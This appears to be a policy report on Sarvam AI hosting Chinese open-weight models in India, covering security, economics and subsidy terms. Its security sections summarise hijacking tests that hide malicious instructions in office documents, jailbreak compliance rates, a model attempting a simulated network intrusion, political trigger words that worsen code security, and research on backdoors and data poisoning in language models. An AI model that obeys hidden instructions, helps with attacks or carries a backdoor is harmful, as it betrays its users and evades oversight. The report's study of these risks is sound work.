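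The software writer Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the requests that ChatGPT can make to outside addresses, but does not try to keep malicious text away from the model.

The insurer can do the same by allowing its agent to contact only a short list of addresses. This works equally well against a model that someone has tricked and one with a backdoor, whatever country the model comes from. It would not stop an agent from doing damage with the tools it is allowed to use, for example by approving a false claim.

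### Tests of hijacking and misuse

The fullest recent test is of GLM-5.2, which Sarvam offered in its August beta and has since replaced with GLM-5.3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published the results in July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as Sarvam does, so the results should apply better to a copy hosted by another company than a test of Z.ai's own service would.

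To test for hijacking, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. For each model, it used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in a trial round. These attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2 on any of four malicious tasks. CAISI then used an automated system to create new attacks for each model on one of those tasks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not for as long as the American closed models.

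An older and much worse result for DeepSeek, from September 2025, still circulates. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek has replaced that model several times since. The GLM-5.2 result also suggests that weakness against hijacking is not a general trait of Chinese models. Developers can train models to resist it, and Z.ai seems to have done so with some success.

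DeepSeek's current models are harder to judge. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own in the spring, it measured only capability and cost. The comparison with GLM-5.2 suggests that DeepSeek V4 is still easier to hijack. An insurer choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' PDFs would therefore have some reason to pay more for GLM-5.3, though CAISI's figures are for GLM-5.2.

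To test for misuse, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

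Part of this gap comes from the test set-up. The American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, as they do for ordinary customers. GLM-5.2 had none, because none come with the downloaded weights. CAISI reasonably compared the products as people would use them, but a host could narrow the gap by adding its own filters. Sarvam's page on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mentions no such filters.

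Kimi K3, the predecessor of the Kimi model in the catalogue, is more capable at cyberattacks. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) describes a joint test in which the British and American institutes told the model to break into a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their filters switched off for the test.

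So the American models would be the more dangerous ones if anyone could remove their filters. Their developers can keep the filters in place because they don't publish the weights. A developer that does publish them, whether Chinese, American or Indian, gives up that control, since people with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Z.ai evidently worries about this too, because it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen the safeguards. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

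Token Factory probably adds little to the risk of misuse. Criminals can already download GLM-5.3 or rent it elsewhere, and a host that knows its customers can at least close the account of anyone who uses the model to attack people.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". When it published the 2025 results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An Indian minister could make the same argument about American AI. The GLM-5.2 assessment is easier to trust because parts of it don't support Lutnick's message. It says the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reports that it got a perfect score against the public hijacking attacks.

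CAISI did not include Sarvam 105B or Gemma in these security tests, so an Indian bank can't use the results to judge whether Sarvam's own model would be safer. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also lists a notice on GLM-5.3, and the figures for that version may well differ.

### Political slant

Most of the evidence on political slant is about earlier versions of the models. In November 2025 CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 matched about the same share in Chinese. In the September test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models.

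This finding is specific to China. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers have to train their models accordingly. Other models may be slanted too. Sarvam 105B, for example, could have slants on Indian politics that CAISI's questions would not pick up.

CAISI did not test any Indian language. This hardly matters for the insurer, but an Indian newspaper or school would want to know what Kimi K3.1 Pro writes in Hindi or Assamese about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, or about the 2020 border clash. The results suggest the slant is strongest in Chinese, so Hindi answers may be closer to the English ones, but this is a guess.

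Hosting a model locally removes any filter that the developer runs outside it. The American security company CrowdStrike tested the original DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, without such a filter, and the model still refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) concludes that this behaviour must be in the weights, in which case it would persist on Indian machines.

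### Trigger words and backdoors

CrowdStrike mainly tested whether political words in a prompt affect the security of the code a model writes. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a short description of the customer to each, such as "for a financial institution based in Taiwan". They tried 121 variations of each task and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model graded the code for security flaws, and its grades matched a human reviewer's about 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 85.

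With no trigger words, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers had flaws. Lawfare reports 16 per cent for a Western open model, so DeepSeek was only slightly worse. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is nearer 43.

Each variation produced only 250 answers, so the percentages represent a rise from about 48 flawed answers to 68. Chance would not usually produce a rise that large in a single comparison, but the most striking result among 121 variations will tend to look worse than it really is. The effect is still probably real, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

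This is the closest thing to a backdoor in the published tests, but CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, with worse code as a side effect. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from alarm about AI-written code, which makes its preference for the innocent explanation more credible.

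CrowdStrike found the effect because it could guess the triggers. A deliberate backdoor could use a trigger that nobody would guess. If it were three random tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000, there would be about 2.2 quadrillion possibilities, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 70 years to try them all. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by questioning the model.

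Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anthropic researchers later detected almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave by examining its internal activity. However, they had planted the backdoor themselves, and it is much less certain that the method would find one that somebody had tried to hide.

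Sarvam could at least try this on the Chinese models it hosts, whereas a bank that rents a closed American model has to trust the developer on this point.

Sarvam's own models could also contain backdoors. The company trained Sarvam 105B on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, where a stranger can plant text that creates a backdoor. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used only 250 planted documents to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor that made them write gibberish.

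Chinese law obliges companies to help the state with intelligence work, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could hardly refuse an order to plant a backdoor in their models' weights. But thousands of researchers can study published weights for years, and a single discovery could ruin the developer's business abroad. A backdoor aimed at insurance companies seems very unlikely. One that responds only to, say, the name of an Indian weapons system would be more valuable and harder to find, so the armed forces have good reason to keep Chinese models away from sensitive work, even if nobody ever finds anything wrong with them.

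For ordinary customers, the sensible test is CrowdStrike's with Indian triggers. CrowdStrike's list included Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea, but nothing Indian. Sarvam or a customer could replace these with Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian Army and the names of public-sector banks. Even if each answer ran to 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code, the output for all 30,250 prompts would cost only about ₹8,300 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at Sarvam's current price. Grading the code would cost extra.

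Sarvam's page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, where a customer choosing a model would look, covers speed, prices, input limits and error codes but reports no safety test. Sarvam may have run one without reporting the result there.

### The security of the host

Even customers who trust the model's weights risk having their prompts and answers stolen. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe an underground trade in which this data "reportedly" sells for about $1,000 a terabyte and can include browser cookies and the internal addresses of core banking systems. They name no source for the price or the contents. One of them is a security researcher, so they may know the trade first-hand, but others can't check the figure.

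Sarvam's traffic on a single DeepSeek model is more than 450 billion tokens a day, or about 1.8 terabytes of text. If the estimate is right, a thief who copied a whole day of it could sell it for only about $1,800. The price is presumably so low because buyers have to search through a great deal of worthless text to find one useful password.

The Dragos report, which the two columnists also cite, is much better evidence that such theft happens. Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods. They tried some of the stolen keys within hours, then looked for more secrets and created accounts for themselves. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting,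 meaning the provider should not store them after answering.

Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise to delete the text afterwards would not have helped. Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," which Constantin (2026) also quotes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Dragos sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but attempts to use the fake keys are strong evidence that someone stole them.

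OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, responded to the findings by dropping three hosts and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's service for one model), some only as a precaution. It announced these changes on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had still not named the three hosts by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and it's unclear whether they are the three that Dragos found.

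Together AI, a well-known American service that Bordoloi compares with Token Factory, also disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July, according to *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026). None of these accounts connects Sarvam with the breaches, but they don't rule out a connection, because Dragos has not named the hosts.

A customer that buys directly from Sarvam has fewer companies to worry about than one that goes through a service like OpenRouter. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that prompts took through the market, and several hundred of them passed through a system it could not identify. An insurer that sends its claims straight to Sarvam should still ask which cloud partners own the machines.

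According to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, India lacks both a mature security standard for inference providers and enough companies that could check those providers independently. General certificates such as ISO 27001 mostly show that a company has sound procedures, but such a company can still fail to notice a theft. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its hosts with planted secrets. An Indian auditor could test Sarvam and its competitors the same way, without needing their permission or seeing any customer's data.

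## Whether selling foreign models funds or displaces Indian ones

Customers who accept the security risks will pay Sarvam to run Chinese models, and Kumar says this income will help build Indian ones. Sarvam's engineers could also get better at running models cheaply, which would lower the price of Sarvam 105B.

Critics fear that customers will settle on DeepSeek and never try Sarvam 105B. Sarvam's engineers would then spend their time getting each new Chinese release to run, and after a few years managers might notice that foreign models bring in most of the money and stop paying for the Indian one.

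Selling foreign models could raise money for Indian ones from some customers and displace Indian ones among others. Which effect is larger depends on revenue, costs and usage by model, and Sarvam has published little about any of them.

### What 450 billion tokens a day are worth

Sarvam AI reported 450 billion tokens a day for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but that total is a poor guide to revenue because the company charges 220 times as much for an output token on this model as for a cached token.

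The table shows the revenue from 450 billion tokens at Sarvam's list prices, for six mixes of cached input, new input and output. One mix is from the insurer's claim in the pricing example. Another, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare prices, is seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. A third comes from a day's figures that DeepSeek published for its own service in early 2025, with 342 billion cached input tokens, 266 billion new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. The last column shows how many GPUs the revenue would pay for at ₹400 an hour each, the old H100 list price.

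| Mix of tokens | Revenue per day (₹ million) | Revenue per year (₹ crore) | GPUs it would rent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cached input | 0.11 | 4 | 12 |
| The insurer's claims | 1.20 | 44 | 125 |
| Artificial Analysis' mix | 3.81 | 139 | 397 |
| All new input | 6.30 | 230 | 656 |
| DeepSeek's mix in 2025 | 7.57 | 276 | 788 |
| All output | 24.75 | 903 | 2,578 |

Real traffic is mostly input. In the voice calls that NVIDIA and Sarvam simulated, input outweighed output 28 to one. Agents send the history of a task again at each step, so much of their input is cached. DeepSeek's figures included chats in its free app, where people send shorter prompts. The insurer's and Artificial Analysis's mixes are therefore probably closer than DeepSeek's to Sarvam's traffic today.

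Even the insurer's mix would bring in ₹44 crore a year, about as much as all of Sarvam earned in the 2026 financial year. The true figure could be lower, since large customers can negotiate discounts and some of the tokens may come from Sarvam's own products.

Sarvam covers its GPU bill only if it needs fewer GPUs than the last column shows. DeepSeek used an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, to process its 776 billion tokens. At that rate, 450 billion tokens would need about 1,050 H800s. Sarvam's work with NVIDIA on its smaller model suggests that a Blackwell with compressed weights can process about twice as many tokens as an H100, so Sarvam would need about 525 Blackwells.

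Those GPUs would cost about ₹5 million a day. With DeepSeek's mix, Sarvam would have ₹2.5 million a day left, or around ₹90 crore a year, to cover salaries and everything else. This estimate is rough. Blackwells may rent for more than ₹400, and Sarvam needs spare capacity for busy hours, but V4.1 Flash probably takes less compute to run than the models DeepSeek was serving in 2025. The service can plausibly make money, though less than the token count suggests.

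### Other companies selling the same models

Anyone can download the same weights, so Sarvam can't charge much more than its competitors. Doubleword, an inference provider, offers the same version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its *Models & Pricing* at $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.60 for output. LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models, lists Sarvam's prices as $0.15 for input and $0.59 for output.

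Sarvam's cached rate is lower, so the insurer would pay about ₹0.27 per claim at Sarvam and ₹0.32 at Doubleword. But Doubleword charges roughly half as much for new input and output if the customer can wait up to 24 hours, which would cut its price per claim to about ₹0.21. Sarvam lists no such discount for language models.

Prices are also falling. During the August beta, Sarvam AI charged ₹19.8 for new input, ₹0.63 for cached input and ₹59.4 for output on the previous DeepSeek Flash model. Processing the insurer's claim would have cost ₹0.37 then, so Sarvam's income from it has fallen by 27 per cent in about three months.

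Together AI and Fireworks AI, the American hosts whose customers Sarvam is trying to win over, have built large businesses on other developers' open-weight models, but neither has become known for leading models of its own. Google is a more encouraging precedent for Sarvam because its cloud division sells competitors' models, including Anthropic's, while the company still develops Gemini. However, Google can pay for Gemini with its advertising income. Sarvam may have had Google's example in mind when it hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) interprets the appointment as a shift in priorities and describes building a sustainable business as the harder test.

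Sarvam has competitors in India too. Business Standard tags its explainer on Token Factory with E2E Networks and IndieRouter. E2E is a listed cloud company that rents out GPUs and hosts open-weight models. IndieRouter appears from its name to be a router like OpenRouter.

BharatRouter, a small router still in developer beta, lets customers restrict requests to routes that keep data in India. It lists Sarvam 105B and a model from Krutrim, and offers to host other open-weight models on demand. Yotta and Krutrim were both running DeepSeek models in India in early 2025.

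These competitors weaken both the argument that selling DeepSeek funds Indian models and the argument that it displaces them. They limit what Sarvam can earn from DeepSeek. They also mean that Sarvam could not protect its own model by removing DeepSeek from its catalogue, because a customer who wanted DeepSeek on Indian machines could buy it from another Indian host, and Sarvam would lose the income.

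### Paying for the trillion-parameter model

Kanchwala reports that Devendra Singh Chaplot, previously at the French developer Mistral, is advising on the trillion-parameter model, and that Sarvam plans to charge far less than its global rivals. She gives no budget for the model, but it can be estimated from the company's earlier models.

By a common rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes six calculations per token for each parameter that the token uses. For Sarvam 105B and 30B together, this comes to about 9.7 × 10²³ calculations, or roughly 900,000 hours on an H100 working at 30 per cent of its peak. Sarvam's subsidised allocation was 17.7 million hours.

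So the main stage may have used only about 5 per cent of the allocation. Reinforcement learning, experiments, failed runs and data preparation all use GPU time, and some of the chips may have been idle. These other uses make the next model's cost very hard to predict.

Suppose the new model uses 49 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The main stage of training would need six times as much computation as it did for the two earlier models, and would cost about ₹76 crore at the tender price of ₹139 an hour. If the other uses of computation also grew sixfold, the total would be about ₹1,500 crore. The real cost is probably between these two figures, because experiments don't have to grow in line with the final model.

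A surplus of ₹90 crore a year would therefore pay for the main stage, but only 6 per cent of the larger bill. It would also come too late for this model, which is due 76 days after Token Factory opened. In that time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would bring in about ₹29 crore before costs, at Artificial Analysis' mix.

Investors are presumably paying for most of this model, since they put in roughly ₹2,800 crore this year. Faisal reports that Sarvam said its subsidised GPU access ended in March 2026, although Krishnan said in November that the ministry's support would continue. Kumar's argument makes more sense for the next model. Growing token sales could also help Sarvam raise money for that model, even if the profit were small.

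### What Sarvam learns by serving other models

Sarvam has already shown that running a busy service can make its own models cheaper. It cut the price of its document-reading model from ₹1.50 to ₹0.50 a page after the model had processed more than 35 million pages. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Slashes Vision API Pricing By 67%* reports that, according to the company, unexpectedly high volumes had forced its engineers to redesign parts of the serving system.

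Some of what engineers learn from DeepSeek should carry over to Sarvam 105B, because the two models are similar enough in design to need similar methods for batching and caching. In November Sarvam cut the combined price for input and output on its own model from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, according to 葉. Competition from DeepSeek in Sarvam's own catalogue may have prompted the cut. The new prices are also introductory, so they don't prove that Sarvam's costs fell as far.

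Cheap serving also helps with one part of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is inference. But serving DeepSeek teaches Sarvam little about choosing training data or keeping a training run stable on thousands of GPUs, the skills it would lose if it stopped building models.

### How Sarvam 105B compares with the models beside it

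The upgraded Sarvam 105B competes with only part of the catalogue. According to Kanchwala, Sarvam puts it in the "Flash-Lite" class of light, cheap models. It competes most directly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen and Gemma. A customer who needs Kimi K3.1 Pro for difficult programming was unlikely to choose the Sarvam model anyway.

The best outside test covers the February version. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April, gave the larger model 18 points on its general index, against 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models of similar size. On hard programming tasks in a terminal, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. Sarvam's model also tended to guess when it lacked a fact. But it scored 25 to GLM-4.5-Air's 21 on tasks that require acting as an agent.

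Sarvam's own results follow much the same pattern. On its model card, the February version leads GLM-4.5-Air by 68.3 to 53.2 on a test of customer-service agents but trails it in repairing software. Sarvam 105B looks better overall on the card than in Artificial Analysis's results, mainly because the card includes several mathematics tests on which the model does well.

The November version may be much better, but the evidence comes from Sarvam. In the comparison Kanchwala cites, it matched Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and scored well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but Kanchwala names none of the Chinese models that Sarvam sells. Artificial Analysis has no score for Sarvam 105B on the current version of its index. *Sarvam-105B*, Sarvam AI's customer page for the model, says the model now runs on the November weights but still shows the February scores.

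Indian languages should be Sarvam's main advantage. Its average score on its Indian-language tests rose from 30.1 for the February version of its model to 79.1 for the November version, 葉 reports. The low starting score is surprising, because Sarvam has claimed since the February version that its model wins 90 per cent of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages. The tests must measure different things, and because Sarvam chooses its own tests, it can choose favourable ones.

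Sarvam trained its model for Indian languages, which is a stronger reason to expect an advantage. An independent test of Sarvam's November model against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in languages such as Tamil and Marathi would be more useful to most Indian buyers than another mathematics score.

Sarvam's advantage in these languages is larger than the price list suggests. A Junior VC estimates that Indian-language text takes three to four times as many tokens on tokenisers designed mainly for English as on one designed for Indian scripts. DeepSeek's price per token is only 1.4 times that of Sarvam 105B, but if a Tamil letter takes three times as many tokens on DeepSeek, reading it costs 4.2 times as much. The gap for DeepSeek's own tokeniser may be smaller, and a customer can measure it by sending the same letter to both models.

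Sarvam 105B cannot read photographs. If the insurer's claims arrive as photographs, choosing DeepSeek does not displace Sarvam 105B, unless the insurer would otherwise have used Sarvam's document reader to turn them into text for the model.

### What customers would have bought otherwise

Sarvam 105B probably had few customers to lose. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted two Indian models among the 257 on sale worldwide in August, and reported that India used American and Chinese models for almost all of its AI work. These findings support Kumar's view that Token Factory mostly competes with imports. Critics can reply that an Indian model with a small share needs every new customer it can get.

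Sarvam's DeepSeek traffic may equal about 15 per cent of India's total use, but it is unclear how much of this traffic replaced imports or whether all of it comes from India. One or two very large customers could account for most of it.

Kumar's reply to critics also weakens the import argument a little. He said many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country, Kanchwala reports. Those companies could not have sent that data to a service abroad. Without Token Factory, they would have used another Indian host, run a model on their own machines or bought Sarvam 105B, so they are the customers Sarvam's own model is most likely to lose to DeepSeek.

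When Token Factory replaces an import, India keeps only part of the money, because much of the GPU rent ultimately pays for imported Nvidia chips.

Sarvam has not published a daily token count for its own models. The closest figure is on an undated overview page, which lists more than 62 million conversations on its platform. If each conversation took 20 requests of the size NVIDIA modelled, the total would be about 4.6 trillion tokens, or ten days of the DeepSeek traffic.

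Tokens are a misleading measure of the business, though, because Sarvam earns much more from speech. At Sarvam's list prices, transcribing a three-minute call costs ₹1.47 and speaking a 1,000-character reply costs ₹2.00. That is about 13 times what the insurer pays DeepSeek's host for one claim. None of the Chinese models in the catalogue produces speech, so a bank that chooses DeepSeek for text might still buy Sarvam's voices.

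Sarvam's products also create steady demand for its own models. Sarvam said in its February release that Sarvam 30B ran Samvaad, its platform for conversational agents. The November upgrade of the larger model is now used in Samvaad and in an office assistant called Indus Cowork. Sarvam published that upgrade six days after opening Token Factory, so its engineers have not abandoned model building. It is too early to tell whether they are spending less time on it.

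Sarvam has a modest financial reason to favour DeepSeek. It takes in 58 per cent more for each of the insurer's claims processed with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash than with Sarvam 105B. If the two models cost about the same to run, a sales team with revenue targets would have little reason to recommend the Indian one.

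## What conditions public support should carry

Sarvam earns more revenue from some customers when they choose DeepSeek over Sarvam 105B. A government that wants Indian models might therefore attach conditions to its support, though India's has so far asked for fairly little.

### What the model builders have to deliver

The public terms come from the call for proposals that the mission opened on 30 January 2025. According to the text in Janmabhumi, applicants had to train on Indian datasets, set milestones, plan for the model's upkeep and follow India's data protection law. The builder keeps the intellectual property, and the government gets a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes.

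Nothing in that text limits a recipient's other commercial services. If anything, it encourages them, since applicants had to include financial projections and MeitY said it would assess commercial viability. Planning to pay for future models by selling inference would have been a reasonable way to address both.

Successful applicants then sign a formal funding or investment agreement, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*. Sarvam's agreement isn't public, so it could contain a restriction that the call for proposals does not. But Krishnan told reporters that he saw no misuse, which he would be unlikely to say if Sarvam had promised the ministry not to sell foreign models.

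The call didn't require a wholly Indian model. Abhishek Singh told applicants they could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the mission's experts, Outlook Business reported. Sarvam took on a harder task. It said in *The government of India selects Sarvam* (2025) that it would build a model "from scratch" that could reason, work by voice and speak Indian languages fluently. *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes the commission as an open-source model with 120 billion parameters and names two public-service uses for it, "2047: Citizen Connect" and "AI4Pragati".

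Sarvam has delivered most of this. Its model has 105 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, but this matters little because size is a poor measure of quality. The two public-service uses are more doubtful. Krishnan mentioned models but neither of these uses when he listed what the mission's support had produced, according to webindia123. If the ministry wanted to press Sarvam on its obligations, it could start by asking about those uses.

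Other builders have been slower than Sarvam, which unveiled its models less than ten months after its selection. The mission has approved 20 models from 12 start-ups, according to Business Standard, which lists releases from Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and ZenteiQ, and a video model called Varya. Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched its Chariot-1 models on 26 November, the day after Krishnan spoke (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Five more companies, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, expect to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months, so some models may appear three years after the call opened.

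The Indian state can set much stricter terms. iDEX, the defence ministry's programme for start-ups, has called for a language model that the navy can run with no outside connection. The navy would own all the code, training data and weights, and its staff would learn to retrain the model without the supplier. The winner would train it on GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, which Sarvam also used.

### Who gets the computing subsidy

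Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's complaint about champions relies on figures from the news site ThePrint, which analysed 304 approvals on the mission's computing portal up to 8 October 2026. The approvals committed ₹1,275 crore (₹12.75 billion) in subsidies. The two columnists report that foundation-model builders got ₹1,058 crore of this, or 83 per cent, through 16 approvals. Government departments and state-owned companies got 12.5 per cent, and researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 per cent, about ₹10 crore. Everyone else got less than 4 per cent.

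Some researchers received ₹18. The mission pays about ₹56 an hour towards an H100, so ₹18 would subsidise roughly 20 minutes.

The imbalance was already present in February, when Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) put the share going to Indian generative models at over 85 per cent. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), an ANI report from August, gives a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects. Sarvam's 2025 allocation alone was 17.7 million, so that total presumably excludes the model builders. If so, the 237 projects together got about half as much computing as Sarvam.

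The critics are right that the computing subsidy goes mostly to a few companies. But any programme that pays for both large models and student projects will spend nearly all its money on the models. Sarvam's 17.7 million GPU hours would give about 105,000 students one GPU each for a week. The figures in the column don't include how many researchers applied or how many the mission refused, so it is impossible to tell whether researchers were turned away or never applied.

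Sarvam doesn't stand out in the figures either. ThePrint counts nine builders, so the average subsidy would be about ₹118 crore, more than the ₹98.68 crore Sarvam is known to have received.

The builders also haven't obviously used up money that researchers could have had. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year and later cut the estimate to ₹800 crore, according to Takshashila. Even if the mission spends its whole ₹1,000 crore budget for 2026–27, it will have used only about ₹1,800 crore of its ₹10,372 crore after three of its five years. Something other than a lack of funds is holding researchers back, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan suspect the rules on eligibility and on how the portal classifies institutions.

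### The critical-sector plan and the consultation paper

A week before Token Factory opened, Business Standard reported a government plan to give Indian models priority, mainly in critical sectors that the government owns or runs, such as defence. Unnamed officials said the government might go further and ask critical departments in Delhi and the states to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely.

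The proposed rule would affect only a small part of Token Factory's market. It depends on who developed a model, so running DeepSeek in India would not make it acceptable to a defence laboratory. Private banks and insurers could still use it. Even for the departments, the rule might not cover a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because "frontier" usually means the most capable models.

The plan would probably help Sarvam 105B. Raghavan asked the government in February to become an early customer for Indian AI, and an instruction to avoid foreign models would have nearly the same effect. But the departments might get a weaker model. One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading ones, but the article doesn't give the test behind that figure.

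The ministry might also have to change its own practice. If any of the open-weight models the government runs internally are foreign, a critical department might have to replace them.

A separate consultation paper on AI regulation is late. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised it within a month, with a focus on safety, deepfakes and skills (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 24 October the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that he was still promising to start consulting on a law in the coming weeks. The ministry has since blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 6 December 2026).

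The topics Vaishnaw announced do not include hosting foreign models or the terms of subsidies. The paper could still affect Token Factory if it proposes safety duties for companies that run models as well as those that train them. This is plausible, since he said industry would have to take the main responsibility for AI's risks. Such duties would presumably apply to every Indian host, including E2E and Yotta, whether or not it had taken public money.

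### How South Korea and Singapore treated Chinese components

South Korea and Singapore have both paid for national models, and they made nearly opposite decisions about Chinese components.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete for state support, including GPUs. They were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI. The ministry required them to build their models from scratch, but it had not defined "from scratch" clearly enough to prevent a public argument.

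On 1 January 2026, the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, the Z.ai model that Sarvam compares with its own. Upstage publicly presented its training records the next day, and the accuser soon apologised.

Naver Cloud could not clear itself this way, because its model used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, to turn images into numbers the language model could process. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the from-scratch requirement and NC AI for its lower score. SK Telecom advanced, although critics had pointed out that its model's design resembled DeepSeek's. In effect, the ministry allowed teams to borrow a published design but not another developer's trained weights.

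The rule applied only to the model each team entered, not to the company's other products. SK Telecom advanced even though its assistant app had already offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Korean rule, Sarvam 105B would presumably have passed, and Token Factory would not have counted against it. But the rule also eliminated one of South Korea's strongest contestants because of a single component. The ministry reopened the contest to fill the gap and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, in February.

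AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, builds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version from scratch in 2023 but then began adapting open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version made by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on text in the region's languages. At its release, this version ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's own tests of those languages.

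AI Singapore had no rule against Chinese weights and seems to have chosen the base model that worked best for its languages. It also kept a version built on Google's Gemma, so it doesn't depend on one supplier. Singapore got a good regional model for much less than it would cost to train one from scratch, but its engineers got less practice at the early stages of training, and the programme depends on what Alibaba and Google publish next.

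India's call for proposals would have allowed either approach, and Sarvam's commission followed the stricter Korean one. Neither country has set a precedent for stopping a company that has built its own model from also selling models built by others.

### Five options

The table compares five policies by their likely cost and the objections they would address. The costs are rough estimates from figures given earlier.

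| Option | Likely cost | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery targets only | Almost nothing | Whether the public got the models it paid for | Most objections to Token Factory |
| Audited separation of subsidised and private computing | Perhaps ₹1 crore for an audit | Whether subsidised GPUs run Chinese models | Whether Sarvam owes more for its head start |
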